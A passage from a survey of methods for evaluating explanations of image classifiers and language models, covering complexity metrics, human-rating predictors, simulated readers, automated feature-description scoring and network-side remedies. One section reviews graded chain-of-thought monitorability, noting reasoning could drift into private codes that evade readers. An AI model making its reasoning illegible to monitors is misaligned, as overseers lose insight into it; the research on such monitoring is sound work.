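An explanation that marks only the decisive pixel scores best on all three measures. Bhatt and colleagues intend this, since they describe the simplest explanation as one concentrated on a single feature. They argue that people can't process a lot of information at once, which is true but only counts against explanations that are too long. A map that marks one of the 47 decisive pixels in the handwritten 7 has an entropy of 0 bits. A map that marks all 47 gets a worse score, 5.6 bits, even though it gives a person more information.

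The dog and the random pixels get the same result because the formulas use only the pixels' scores, not their positions. JPEG size would separate these two maps, since a solid shape compresses better than scattered dots. None of these measures uses the network, so a map that marks one randomly chosen pixel, with no connection to the answer, also has an entropy of 0 bits. A map of the husky's face can score better than a correct map of the snow because the face is smaller.

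Chalasani and colleagues want irrelevant features to have negligible scores, which is a more careful aim than brevity. The Gini index can't measure this, because it doesn't distinguish a map that leaves out irrelevant pixels from one that leaves out important ones. The picture also affects the index. Most of an MNIST image is black, so its maps tend to be sparse whatever the network does. Chalasani and colleagues therefore compare networks by the change in the index on the same pictures.

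*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, still uses entropy, along with the fraction of features whose scores exceed a threshold. It computes both over groups of features, which could help if the groups mean something to a reader.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compare features to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar to show why the choice of features matters. In these terms, the decisive pixel is a one-letter message in an alphabet nobody reads. They propose scoring the features separately, using the mutual information between the features and the original input. They count features with low mutual information as simpler because they discard detail. But scrambling the pixels of every picture by a fixed rule loses no information,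 so the scrambled pixels get the same score as the originals.

In one of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's own tests, a decision tree used handwriting measurements to identify which medieval copyist had written a passage. Replacing three of the ten measurements with the meaningless value −10 lowered the mutual information from 8.80 to 3.70, so the features counted as simpler. On average, the features kept as much information about the tree's answers as before. But the replacement removed a measurement that mattered for the prediction they were studying, and LIME's explanation of that prediction was wrong. They accept that mutual information may not track how inaccurate an explanation is.

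### Holding the marked pixels fixed

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also propose a measure that does use the network, called effective complexity. The tester keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features at their real values, gives the others random values, and measures how far the output moves from the original output $y^*$. The effective complexity is the smallest $k$ that keeps the average error below a tolerance $\epsilon$:

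$$k^* = \min\Big\{k : \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y^*, f(x_{M_k}, X_{\text{rest}})\big)\big] < \epsilon\Big\}$$

where $M_k$ is the set of $k$ top features, $X_{\text{rest}}$ stands for the random values and $\ell$ measures the error.

In the photograph of two ships, suppose the tester hides each free patch half the time and measures the error as the fall in the probability of "ship". Fixing the left hull and left funnel keeps a whole ship in view, so the error is zero and the one-ship map has an effective complexity of 2. If the tester fixes the two hulls instead, both funnels disappear a quarter of the time. The probability then falls by 0.8, so the average error is 0.2. The two-hull map therefore needs a third patch if the tolerance is 0.1, but the two maps tie if it is 0.25.

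The map that marks only the decisive pixel scores badly on this measure. If the other 1,023 pixels of the altered dog picture take random values, keeping that one fixed won't preserve the answer "ship". The tester has to fix more pixels, but the map gives all the others a score of zero, so it doesn't show which to choose. The false map of the husky's face also scores badly, because changing the snow changes the answer. As with deletion, though, the result depends on the replacement values. If the random values stay very close to the real ones, the answer never changes and every map has an effective complexity of 1.

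Effective complexity combines a test of sufficiency with a count, and an explanation can do well on both without being understandable. Carter and colleagues' subsets pass the test easily if the tester replaces the other pixels with the average colour, as they did, instead of random values. But people recognised few of the pictures, even from larger subsets.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that a low effective complexity also makes an explanation broad, because the unimportant features can change freely without much effect on the output. That is an advantage over the decisive pixel. But the explanation is broad only across pictures that share the fixed pixels, and a person trying to predict the network is usually looking at a different photograph. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez want to use their metrics to choose which explanations are worth testing with people, not to replace those experiments.

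### Imitating people's ratings

A model can also learn how people rate explanations. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected ratings from 24 people on explanations for 1,000 pictures. The explanations came from 20 methods, some of which produced heat maps while others listed concepts such as parts of an animal. Each picture had about 21 explanations, and five people answered six questions about each explanation, for a total of about 633,000 ratings, or 26,000 per person.

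The researchers then trained a small network, called PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. For a heat map, they lay the map over the picture, use an existing vision-language model to turn the result into a list of numbers, and add the class label. They tested the network on pictures and explanation methods it hadn't seen in training. The table shows how well the network agrees with the most common of the five ratings for four of the questions. On the scale used, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and larger disagreements count more. The last column shows how well a single person agrees with the same common rating.

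| Question | PASTA-score | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Is this how I would explain the class? | 0.471 | 0.849 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.459 | 0.845 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.237 | 0.731 |
| Could a large number of people understand it? | 0.219 | 0.748 |

The human figures are probably a little too high, because each person's own rating is one of the five used to find the most common rating. PASTA-score is still far behind, and it is weakest on the two questions about understanding. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that these questions are more subjective, and people did agree on them less. In their applications, the researchers use the version of PASTA-score trained on the first question, which measures plausibility.

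PASTA-score has no access to the network that the map is supposed to explain. If one network relies on the husky's face and another on the snow, a map of the face gets the same score for both. When Kazmierczak and colleagues made RISE rate its random masks by PASTA-score instead of the network's class probability, the resulting maps marked unimportant regions as important and omitted some that were important. They warn that relying too heavily on the score produces explanations that don't reflect the network's true behaviour.

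They also found that the score favours large heat maps, so the single pixel would probably score low. That result would be right, but size is a poor reason for it. If a network recognises huskies by a small tag on the collar, a faithful heat map has to be small, and it would lose marks for the same reason.

In another application, the researchers picked the map with the highest PASTA-score for each picture. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the total score of the removed pixels and the resulting fall in the output, which is similar to a measure that Bhatt and colleagues define. The chosen maps averaged 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the maps. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that a developer can make explanations more interpretable without making them less faithful, but both averages are so close to zero that the maps had very little faithfulness to lose.

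They also checked PASTA-score against an earlier benchmark that measures how far each method's maps are from simulated human ones. They call the two rankings consistent. Both put Guided Backpropagation last of three methods, but RISE scores clearly better than Grad-CAM on the earlier benchmark and slightly worse on PASTA-score.

The maps people prefer can conflict with accuracy in more realistic cases too. Some methods scored lower when Kazmierczak and colleagues applied them to larger vision transformers, and they think stray marks in the background are the most likely cause. Large transformers seem to store information in background patches. If so, the marks may accurately show where the network stores information, even though no person would explain a picture of a dog by pointing to the background.

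### Predicting which neurons people can interpret

A unit is a single neuron, or a group of neurons that apply the same filter. To test whether people can interpret one, researchers show them pictures that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then show two new pictures and ask which one activates the unit strongly. People can answer reliably only if they see a pattern in the examples that also holds for the new pictures.

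*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) released more than 130,000 human answers from experiments of this kind. Larger models and training sets hadn't made units easier to interpret. The researchers also expected that units responding to only a few pictures might be easier to interpret, because people could more readily spot one very specific feature, but they found no meaningful relationship. Sparseness here concerns how many pictures a unit responds to, whereas Chalasani and colleagues measure sparseness across the pixels in a map. The result still shows that a plausible link between sparseness and understanding can fail when tested.

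Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replace the person with a model of visual similarity. In outline, the model compares each new picture $q$ with $K$ strongly activating examples $r_i^+$ and $K$ weakly activating examples $r_i^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s(q, r_i^+) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s(q, r_i^-)$$

where $s$ is the similarity between two pictures. The picture with the higher value is the model's choice, and a unit gets a high Machine Interpretability Score if the choices are clear and correct across many such tests. The score reproduces the ranking of models in the human data, with a strong correlation, according to the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a web page that accompanies the paper. Zimmermann and colleagues also confirmed its predictions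 in a new experiment with people.

The dog pixel would probably score low on this test. Suppose the pixel at row 12, column 20 is decisive in the strongly activating pictures but not in the weakly activating ones. Neither people nor a similarity model would be likely to find what the strongly activating pictures had in common, so both would do little better than guess. The test works here because it uses new pictures.

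An explanation that is readable but false is harder to detect. If every example that activates a unit shows a husky on snow, a person may conclude that the unit detects huskies when it detects snow. That person will still choose correctly as long as the new pictures also show huskies on snow.

The result also depends on how closely the similarity model matches people. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tried the same idea with LPIPS, which agreed with people about the early layers of a ResNet50 but was less accurate for later ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that models were easier to interpret when they grouped things into the same broad categories as people do, and that agreement with people about fine visual detail mattered less. A measure that compares mainly colours and textures may therefore miss what people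 recognise in the later layers.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes similar measures, including one for how clear the common theme of a set of examples is. The measures often did better than the participants in its user studies, and the paper suggests they can be more reliable than people. That could be true if the participants were tired or careless, because a good measure may then represent a typical attentive person better than any one participant does. But if the measures did better by using patterns that people can't see, they overestimate how clear the examples are to people.

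General-purpose AI models can also act as raters. In a pilot study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four generated pictures for each of 100 features. They described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The people and both AI models rated the same method highest out of three. If both models had picked a method at random, they would both have matched the people one time in nine, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

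The study also checked whether different raters gave similar descriptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, lists a related measure: how much people agree when they interpret the same explanation. The decisive pixel would score perfectly, because everyone would read the coordinates the same way. Agreement shows that an explanation is unambiguous, which is only one part of being informative.

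### Training a computer to use the explanation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy at predicting a model's behaviour with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. Colin and colleagues use the ratio of the two accuracies instead. A simulated reader can take the person's place in this kind of test.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call their version SimEvals. They decide what a participant would see, such as the input and an explanation, and train a program to do the participant's task from the same information. They then measure the program's accuracy on new cases. They tried it on three tasks: predicting a model's answers, finding faults in a model and reasoning about altered inputs. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, says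 that when one type of explanation clearly helps people more than another, the simulation can show the gap too.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals with an existing study of people detecting fraud. Neither showed a significant difference between three explanation methods. The paper presents this agreement as evidence for using SimEvals before an expensive study, but notes that the statistical power was limited. The two may therefore agree only because neither could have detected a difference.

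The dog pixel would probably fail SimEvals. A program trained on a few altered pictures, each with one marked pixel, could predict little about the network's answers to other photographs. With many thousands of examples, it might learn which colours in which places tend to produce "ship". The explanations would then be informative as a collection, though a person couldn't learn the pattern by looking through them.

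A clear but false explanation also won't mislead the program for long, because its training includes the network's real answers. If the maps always highlight faces but the answers depend on the snow, the program can learn to ignore the maps, whereas a person is more likely to believe them. The survey of user studies mentions cognitive biases as one reason simulations can't yet replace people, and unjustified trust in a clear picture is such a bias.

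The bigger problem is that a program can use information that people can't. A few lines of code could add up the values in BagNet's maps and almost always pick the right one of four, which people often failed to do. Carter and colleagues' retrained networks, which were in effect also simulated readers, classified the 51-pixel pictures far more accurately than the volunteers did. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the volunteers had no training on reduced pictures, but practice seems very unlikely to have closed it.

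Making an explanation unreadable to people may not affect how well a trained program uses it. Many simple networks treat their inputs as a list, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so they learn equally well, on average, when every picture and map is scrambled by the same fixed rule. SimEvals can therefore show that an explanation contains too little information to help with a task, but if it contains enough, someone still has to test whether people can extract it.

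### Letting a language model play the reader

Explanations in words allow a different test. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines counterfactual simulatability, in which a reader sees a model's answer and its explanation, then infers what the model would answer to other questions. The reader may also reply that the explanation doesn't settle the matter. Let $M(x')$ be the model's answer to a new question $x'$, let $h(x')$ be the reader's inference, and let $\bot$ mean "can't tell". The precision of an explanation is

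$$\text{Precision} = P\big(h(x') = M(x') \;\big|\; h(x') \ne \bot\big)$$

A second measure, generality, is high if the explanation lets the reader answer a wide variety of new questions.

Precision and generality distinguish the decisive pixel from a readable but false rule. Suppose a reader tries to predict the classifier's answers to 100 new photographs and to two versions of the dog picture, with the pixel's old and new colours. The explanation "the pixel in row 12, column 20" lets the reader predict only the answers to the two versions of the dog picture. Both predictions are right, so the explanation has a precision of 1, which would look ideal if reported alone, but its generality is very low. The false rule "it answers 'ship' when there is water in the picture" lets the reader make a prediction for all 100 photographs, so its generality is high. If 55 of those predictions are correct,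 its precision is only 0.55.

However, precision has no baseline, so an explanation gets credit even if the reader could have guessed the model's answers without it. Hong and Roth therefore ask readers, both people and language models, to predict the answers first without the explanation and then with it.

A strong reader can bias this comparison in either direction. It may pick up hints in the wording or remember long lists of conditions that would overwhelm a person, which makes the explanation look more useful than it is. But if the reader can already predict the model's answers, the explanation may look less useful than it is. A copy of the model, for example, could predict them by answering the questions itself, so the explanation would add nothing even if it would help a person.

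### Scoring descriptions of features

Language models can also test short descriptions of what happens inside another model. In a method Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model writes a description of a neuron, such as "responds to words about ships". A second model uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word in a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Researchers now often apply the method to a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a language model's internal values as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

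The same test on an image network could give the highest possible score to a one-pixel description. Suppose a hidden unit copies the brightness of the pixel in row 12, column 20. A description that says so is easy to read and predicts the unit's value for every picture. A false description would fail the test, but even a perfect one doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the value. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites 2023 work by Huang and colleagues in which an explanation could get a high score and still miss the neuron's causal role.

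*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows a further limit. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and one with random parameters has learned nothing. Yet the features that researchers extract from it can score about as well as those from a trained one. This can happen because a random network still receives real text, and one of its features might respond to a particular word. "Responds to the word 'ship'" would then be a correct and understandable description of the feature, but the network would only have passed that pattern on from the text.

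*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a similar problem with another automatic score, for whether a list of words forms a coherent group. The paper's method for translating a model's internal values into words raised this score even for randomly generated matrices. Without the comparison to random matrices, the method would have seemed a much bigger improvement than it was.

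Chen found that some tests can be passed without reading the description. Neuronpedia, a public website of language-model features, stores results from a test called fuzzing. The test gives a language model a description and a short text with some tokens (words or parts of words) marked, and the model must classify the marked tokens as fitting the description or not. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on texts that activate the feature and the accuracy on texts that don't, so guessing gives 0.5.

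The texts that activate a feature are usually 17 tokens long, with the strongest response on the ninth. Chen's rule is to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 random features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the rule scored 0.979. The language models that Neuronpedia used in early 2025 scored 0.838.

To see how this can happen, suppose the ninth token is marked in 96% of the activating texts and 1% of the others. The rule is then right 96% and 99% of the time, for a score of 0.975. Chen proves a general limit for any rule $g$ that reads only the marks:

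$$BA(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + TV\big)$$

where $BA$ is balanced accuracy and $TV$ is the largest difference between the two groups of texts in the probability of any pattern of marks. If the marks followed the same distribution in both groups, $TV$ would be 0 and no such rule could beat guessing.

The figure of 0.979 is less certain than it looks, because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks and Chen had to reconstruct them from the website's code. If the marks on the non-activating texts were really in random places, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. But another rule, which uses only the number of marks and so doesn't depend on this part of the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

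We can't tell from a score of 0.838 whether the language models understood the descriptions, because Chen's rule ignores the descriptions and scores higher. This doesn't prove that the models used the same rule, and they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best rule that ignores the descriptions alongside the model's own, and testing the model with each feature given another feature's description.

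In a version of the test without the clue about position, shuffling the descriptions made the predictions much worse, as it should. A commercial model called Jev predicted the responses of 49 features with a correlation of 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. A smaller open model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were therefore using the descriptions. No people took part, so the test can't show whether a person could have used them too.

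### Rating written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses another model to grade this text for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer). On a set of difficult tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 scored above 99% for legibility. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored above 99% for coverage.

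The two ratings describe the dog pixel well, since "The pixel in row 12, column 20" is perfectly legible but has poor coverage because no reader could get from it to "ship". A false but readable explanation can score well on both. "The picture shows a hull and a funnel, so it is a ship" is easy to follow and leads to the answer, even if the network never used the hull or the funnel. Coverage depends on whether the reasoning would lead a reader to the answer, and the model may have reached that answer another way. The grader sometimes noticed that the reasoning contradicted part of the final answer, but coverage isn't meant to penalise such contradictions directly.

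When nearly every model scores above 99%, we can't learn much from the ratings about which one is easiest to follow. The ratings may still help detect a loss of legibility, since a model whose reasoning drifted into private abbreviations or a mixture of codes should score lower. The paper warns that the high scores may not last.

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, and the researchers got similar results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This makes it less likely that the grader just scored its own writing too highly, but the two models are closely related. Both may also be better at the tasks than most people, and a grader that can solve a problem itself may miss a skipped step because it can fill the gap. A more direct test of coverage would give people the reasoning without the final answer and record how often they reach the model's answer.

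## Should one repair the explanation or the network?

When a search for an explanation returns 51 scattered dots or a single pixel, researchers disagree about what has gone wrong. Some think the problem is the search and restrict it to explanations people can read, while others think it is the network and train it differently. Carter and colleagues argue that the unreadable explanation may be correct, and that tidying it up would hide a fault in the network.

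### Smooth masks of a fixed size

Fong and Vedaldi's original search for a mask had to balance the network's score against the mask's size and smoothness. Changing the weight on any of these gives a different mask, and nothing in the formula shows which mask is better. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the size in advance:

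$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|}{\operatorname{argmax}} \;\; \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the fraction to keep, $m \otimes x$ is the picture with everything outside the mask blurred, and $\Phi$ is the network's score for the class. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains only smooth masks. To make one, the computer picks points on a coarse grid, spreads each into a soft-edged disc and takes the highest value where discs overlap, so a mask can't be a single pixel. The researchers run the search for six areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, and keep the smallest mask for which the masked picture scores at least as high as the whole picture.

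The resulting masks usually cover the object or a distinctive part of it, such as the fretboard of a banjo. One common test checks whether a map's highest point falls inside the object. On photographs from a standard collection, the masks passed 88.0% of the time with VGG16, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM and 69.6% for always choosing the centre. With a ResNet50, Grad-CAM passed 90.4% of the time and the masks 88.9%. This test measures agreement with people about where the object is, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues tested the same method on people and found a small gain on ordinary ImageNet classes and a significant loss on dog breeds.

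The smoothness rule discards any evidence finer than a disc. Fong and colleagues write that no smaller mask could produce an equally high score, but this holds at most for the smooth masks in their search, since a few scattered pixels may score as high. Smoothness also doesn't guarantee that the mask shows what the network normally uses. In one photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole, so the search had found what activates the network most strongly.

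### Blocking evidence that wasn't in the picture

Wagner and colleagues object that smooth masks can't show fine details, such as tiny bleeding vessels in a photograph of the eye. Their 2019 method lets the search treat every pixel separately but restricts what happens inside the network. For a neuron whose output is never negative, the rule is

$$0 \le h_i(e) \le h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's response to the original picture and $h_i(e)$ is its response to the explanation, a partly erased copy of the picture. If a neuron responds to the original with a strength of 2, its response to the explanation should lie between 0 and 2. If it was off, it should stay off. The researchers don't alter the network to enforce this. They block the gradients that would push a neuron outside its range.

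To test the rule, they chose 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tried to "explain" a class that the network considered extremely unlikely, such as "limousine" for a picture of an agama. Without the rule, the search produced the absent class for every picture on all four networks. With the rule, it succeeded on 0.2% of pictures for VGG16 and on none for the other three.

The explanations also scored well on deletion, with 0.064 on a ResNet50 compared with 0.108 for RISE. That comparison is biased towards them, because they come from a search for pixels whose removal lowers the class probability, which is nearly what deletion measures. Better evidence comes from 89 photographs of the retina. The new method detected small red lesions in 86% of the photographs that had them, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on coarse heat maps.

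Fine detail also helped Wagner and colleagues correctly predict how a network would behave. Explanations of school buses kept the colour yellow, whereas those of minivans kept mainly edges. The researchers then swapped the colour channels of pictures that VGG16 had classified correctly. Only 8.3% of the 42 school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivans. The samples were small, however, and the readers were experts.

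The rule discards any explanation that works by creating new features. It would probably exclude the yellow pixel as an explanation of the original dog photograph, since a bright new colour is likely to switch on neurons that the photograph left off. This makes sense if someone wants to know what the network detected in the dog, but it also leaves out a true and perhaps alarming fact about how easily the network's answer changes. The altered photograph already contains the yellow pixel, so the rule gives no reason to exclude it there.

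### Patches instead of pixels

Bassan and Katz keep the strict logical definition of a sufficient subset but apply it to bundles, which are patches of related neighbouring pixels. They look for a set of bundles that guarantees the answer whatever happens to the rest of the picture. The pixels in those bundles form a sufficient subset in the original sense, so the proof still holds.

The change makes the search much faster but the explanations larger. On the handwritten digits, only 16% of the pixel-by-pixel searches finished within an hour, while all the bundle searches finished, in 115 seconds on average. For each explanation, the program also computes a lower limit on the size of the smallest possible one. Explanations made of single pixels were at most 1.61 times that limit on average, and those made of bundles at most 5.13 times. Some of the increase in this ratio may come from a weaker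 limit, because proving that a bundle is necessary only proves that at least one of its pixels is.

Bassan and Katz say the bundle explanations are less complex and easier to understand, but they base this on their own impression of example pictures and report no test with other people.

Bundles discard exact positions. Suppose someone divides the dog photograph into 64 patches of 16 pixels. The patch with the decisive pixel can change the answer, so it must appear in every bundle explanation. A reader would see a small square, perhaps containing some fur, and might well conclude that the network had recognised the fur. The guarantee would be correct, but the reader wouldn't learn the most surprising fact, that one of the 16 pixels is enough to change the answer.

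### Showing what the network sees, as well as where

Concept-based explanations replace pixels with visual patterns that recur across many pictures. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find these patterns automatically:

1. Collect the pictures to which the network gives a certain answer, including its mistakes, and cut them into smaller crops.
2. Run the crops through the network and record the values in one of its later layers as a table $A$, with one row per crop.
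3. Approximate the table as $A \approx UW^{\top}$, where no entry in $U$ or $W$ is negative. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a crop contains.
4. Show people the crops that contain the most of each concept.
5. Measure how much each concept affects the answer.

If a concept seems to mix several things, the procedure can split it by repeating the third step on an earlier layer.

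For the last step, the computer multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and observes how the network's output varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the output and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variation that remains when only concept $i$ varies. If the output were $3M_1 + M_2$, the first concept would have an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

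In one example, a ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map showed where the evidence was but not what it meant. CRAFT identified the two most influential concepts as dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow. Someone who sees this can understand the mistake and guess which other pictures might cause the same one.

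Fel and colleagues also repeated the Utility test from 2021. The table compares their results with the best attribution map for each task and with ACE, an older concept method. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
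| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, CRAFT removed about 86% of people's errors, compared with 54% for the best map. For leaves, it was hardly better than the best maps. For foxes, people who saw CRAFT's concepts predicted only about 52% of the network's answers, which was worse than people who saw no explanation and barely better than guessing.

The fox result is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method. If maps failed on foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is, adding the "what" should have helped. Either the concepts weren't the ones that separate the two foxes, or people couldn't tell the concepts apart. The newer concept explanations in *VisionLogic* didn't help with foxes either.

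In a separate test of understandability, people saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the finer sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, although the experts' improvement may be due to chance. People can therefore recognise many of the concepts, but this doesn't show that they can predict what the network will do.

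CRAFT discards whatever the approximation $UW^{\top}$ leaves out. The researchers tested faithfulness by removing concepts from the approximation in order of importance and measuring the fall in the network's score. The Sobol indices gave a better order than an older measure based on gradients. But this test compares ways of ranking the concepts and doesn't measure evidence that never became a concept. A yellow pixel that occurs in one picture is unlikely to become a concept, since the method looks for patterns shared by many crops. For the altered dog photograph, CRAFT might report a little "hull" and a little "water". That could accurately describe the later layer, where the pixel's effect has spread and may resemble evidence for a ship. But the mistake would then seem understandable, and the reader wouldn't learn that the pixel caused it unless the concept's location happened to mark that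 pixel.

### Does the explanation still depend on the network?

Tidying an explanation risks producing a picture that no longer has much to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test for this by replacing the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and making a new saliency map after each step. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change.

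Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradient by setting negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive outlines. These outlines stayed the same even when every parameter was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

After several stages of randomisation, a person could still make out the shape of a bird in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, although which pixels counted for or against the answer had become unrelated to the original map. The shape survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of zero, so their scores are also zero and the map will look like the digit even if the network is random.

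Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and someone judging the map by eye could easily have mistaken it for a real explanation.

These results are a reason for caution about readable maps in general, but they don't rule out every constraint. Fong and colleagues ran the parameter test on their smooth masks, and the masks changed considerably in the examples they show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and the transformer's maps also changed when the researchers randomised its parameters.

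According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the test's results depend on the task. If a photograph contains a single bird on a plain background, maps from a trained network and a random one may both mark the bird because there is nothing else to mark. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the right object for a trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random one. Guided Backpropagation's poor reputation may be partly due to the pictures in the original test.

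Passing the test doesn't show that a map is faithful either. A program could use the network's parameters to seed a random-number generator and then mark pixels at random. Its maps would pass because they would change completely whenever the parameters changed, but they would explain nothing. The test also can't detect omissions. A smooth mask may respond to every change in the parameters and still leave out a decisive pixel because its smallest disc is too big.

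### Making the network easier to explain

Besides the gap that CRAFT tries to fill, Fel gives another possible reason why attribution maps helped people so little, which is that the networks themselves may not reason enough like people. If so, a better explanation method won't help much, because there is nothing sensible for it to find.

Adversarial training is an obvious remedy, but it doesn't always prevent meaningless explanations. If attackers can't change the answer with invisible patterns, the network should have to rely on visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues expected that faithful explanations would make sense to people only if researchers changed the training. But Carter and colleagues found meaningless sufficient subsets even for an adversarially trained network. Both can be right, because adversarial training usually protects a network only against small changes to each pixel. Replacing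 95% of a picture with the average colour changes many pixels much more, so we can't infer much from the training about what the network will do.

A 1-Lipschitz network has a firmer limit on how fast its output can change. For every class $c$ and every pair of pictures $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|f_c(x) - f_c(x')\big| \le \|x - x'\|_2$$

where $f_c$ is the score for the class before the network converts scores into probabilities. With colours scaled from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves a picture a distance of at most $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The gap between two classes' scores can then change by at most twice that, or about 3.46. If "dog" leads every other class by more than 3.46, the picture has no decisive pixel, and no cleverer attack will find one. Pictures with a smaller lead may still have one. The condition also doesn't require the network to use features that people recognise, though Fel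 reports a link between this kind of robustness and explanations that agree with human reasoning.

A more direct approach is to train the network to give the same explanations as people. In outline, the training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, d(\phi, \phi_{\text{human}})$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $\phi$ is the network's attribution map, $\phi_{\text{human}}$ is a map of what people consider important, and $d$ measures the difference. Fel reports that networks trained to imitate human explanations adopted human strategies on new pictures and, surprisingly, became more accurate.

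If the network has changed its strategy, its explanations become more plausible without becoming less faithful. But training can also lower $d$ by changing the map without changing what the network relies on. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against confusing the two. To tell them apart, a researcher could alter the parts of the picture that the new maps leave unmarked and check whether the network's answer stays the same. Carter and colleagues point out that the method also needs somebody to mark the correct pixels, and nobody knows which pixels those are for leaves that people can't tell apart.

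### Ensembles and missing pixels

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies that need no human maps. An ensemble averages the scores that several separately trained networks give the same picture. Input dropout randomly sets a fifth of the pixels to zero, both in training and in use. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly, for the ordinary test pictures and for versions with noise, blur and other damage.

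| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet18 | 95.2 | 75.1 |
| Five ResNet18s, averaged | 96.1 | 77.0 |
| One ResNet18 with input dropout | 94.2 | 80.4 |

Dropout lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on ordinary pictures and raised it by about five on damaged ones. ResNet20 and VGG16 showed the same pattern, with losses of 1.5 and 2.6 points and gains of about six.

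Both remedies also enlarged the sufficient subsets. Carter and colleagues treat this as progress because their volunteers recognised more pictures when they saw more pixels. However, the volunteers saw subsets from single networks. A subset that is sufficient for one network is rarely sufficient for another, so an ensemble's subset may be larger only because it combines several meaningless patterns. If each of five networks needed its own 25 pixels, the ensemble's subset could contain up to 125 pixels and be no easier to recognise.

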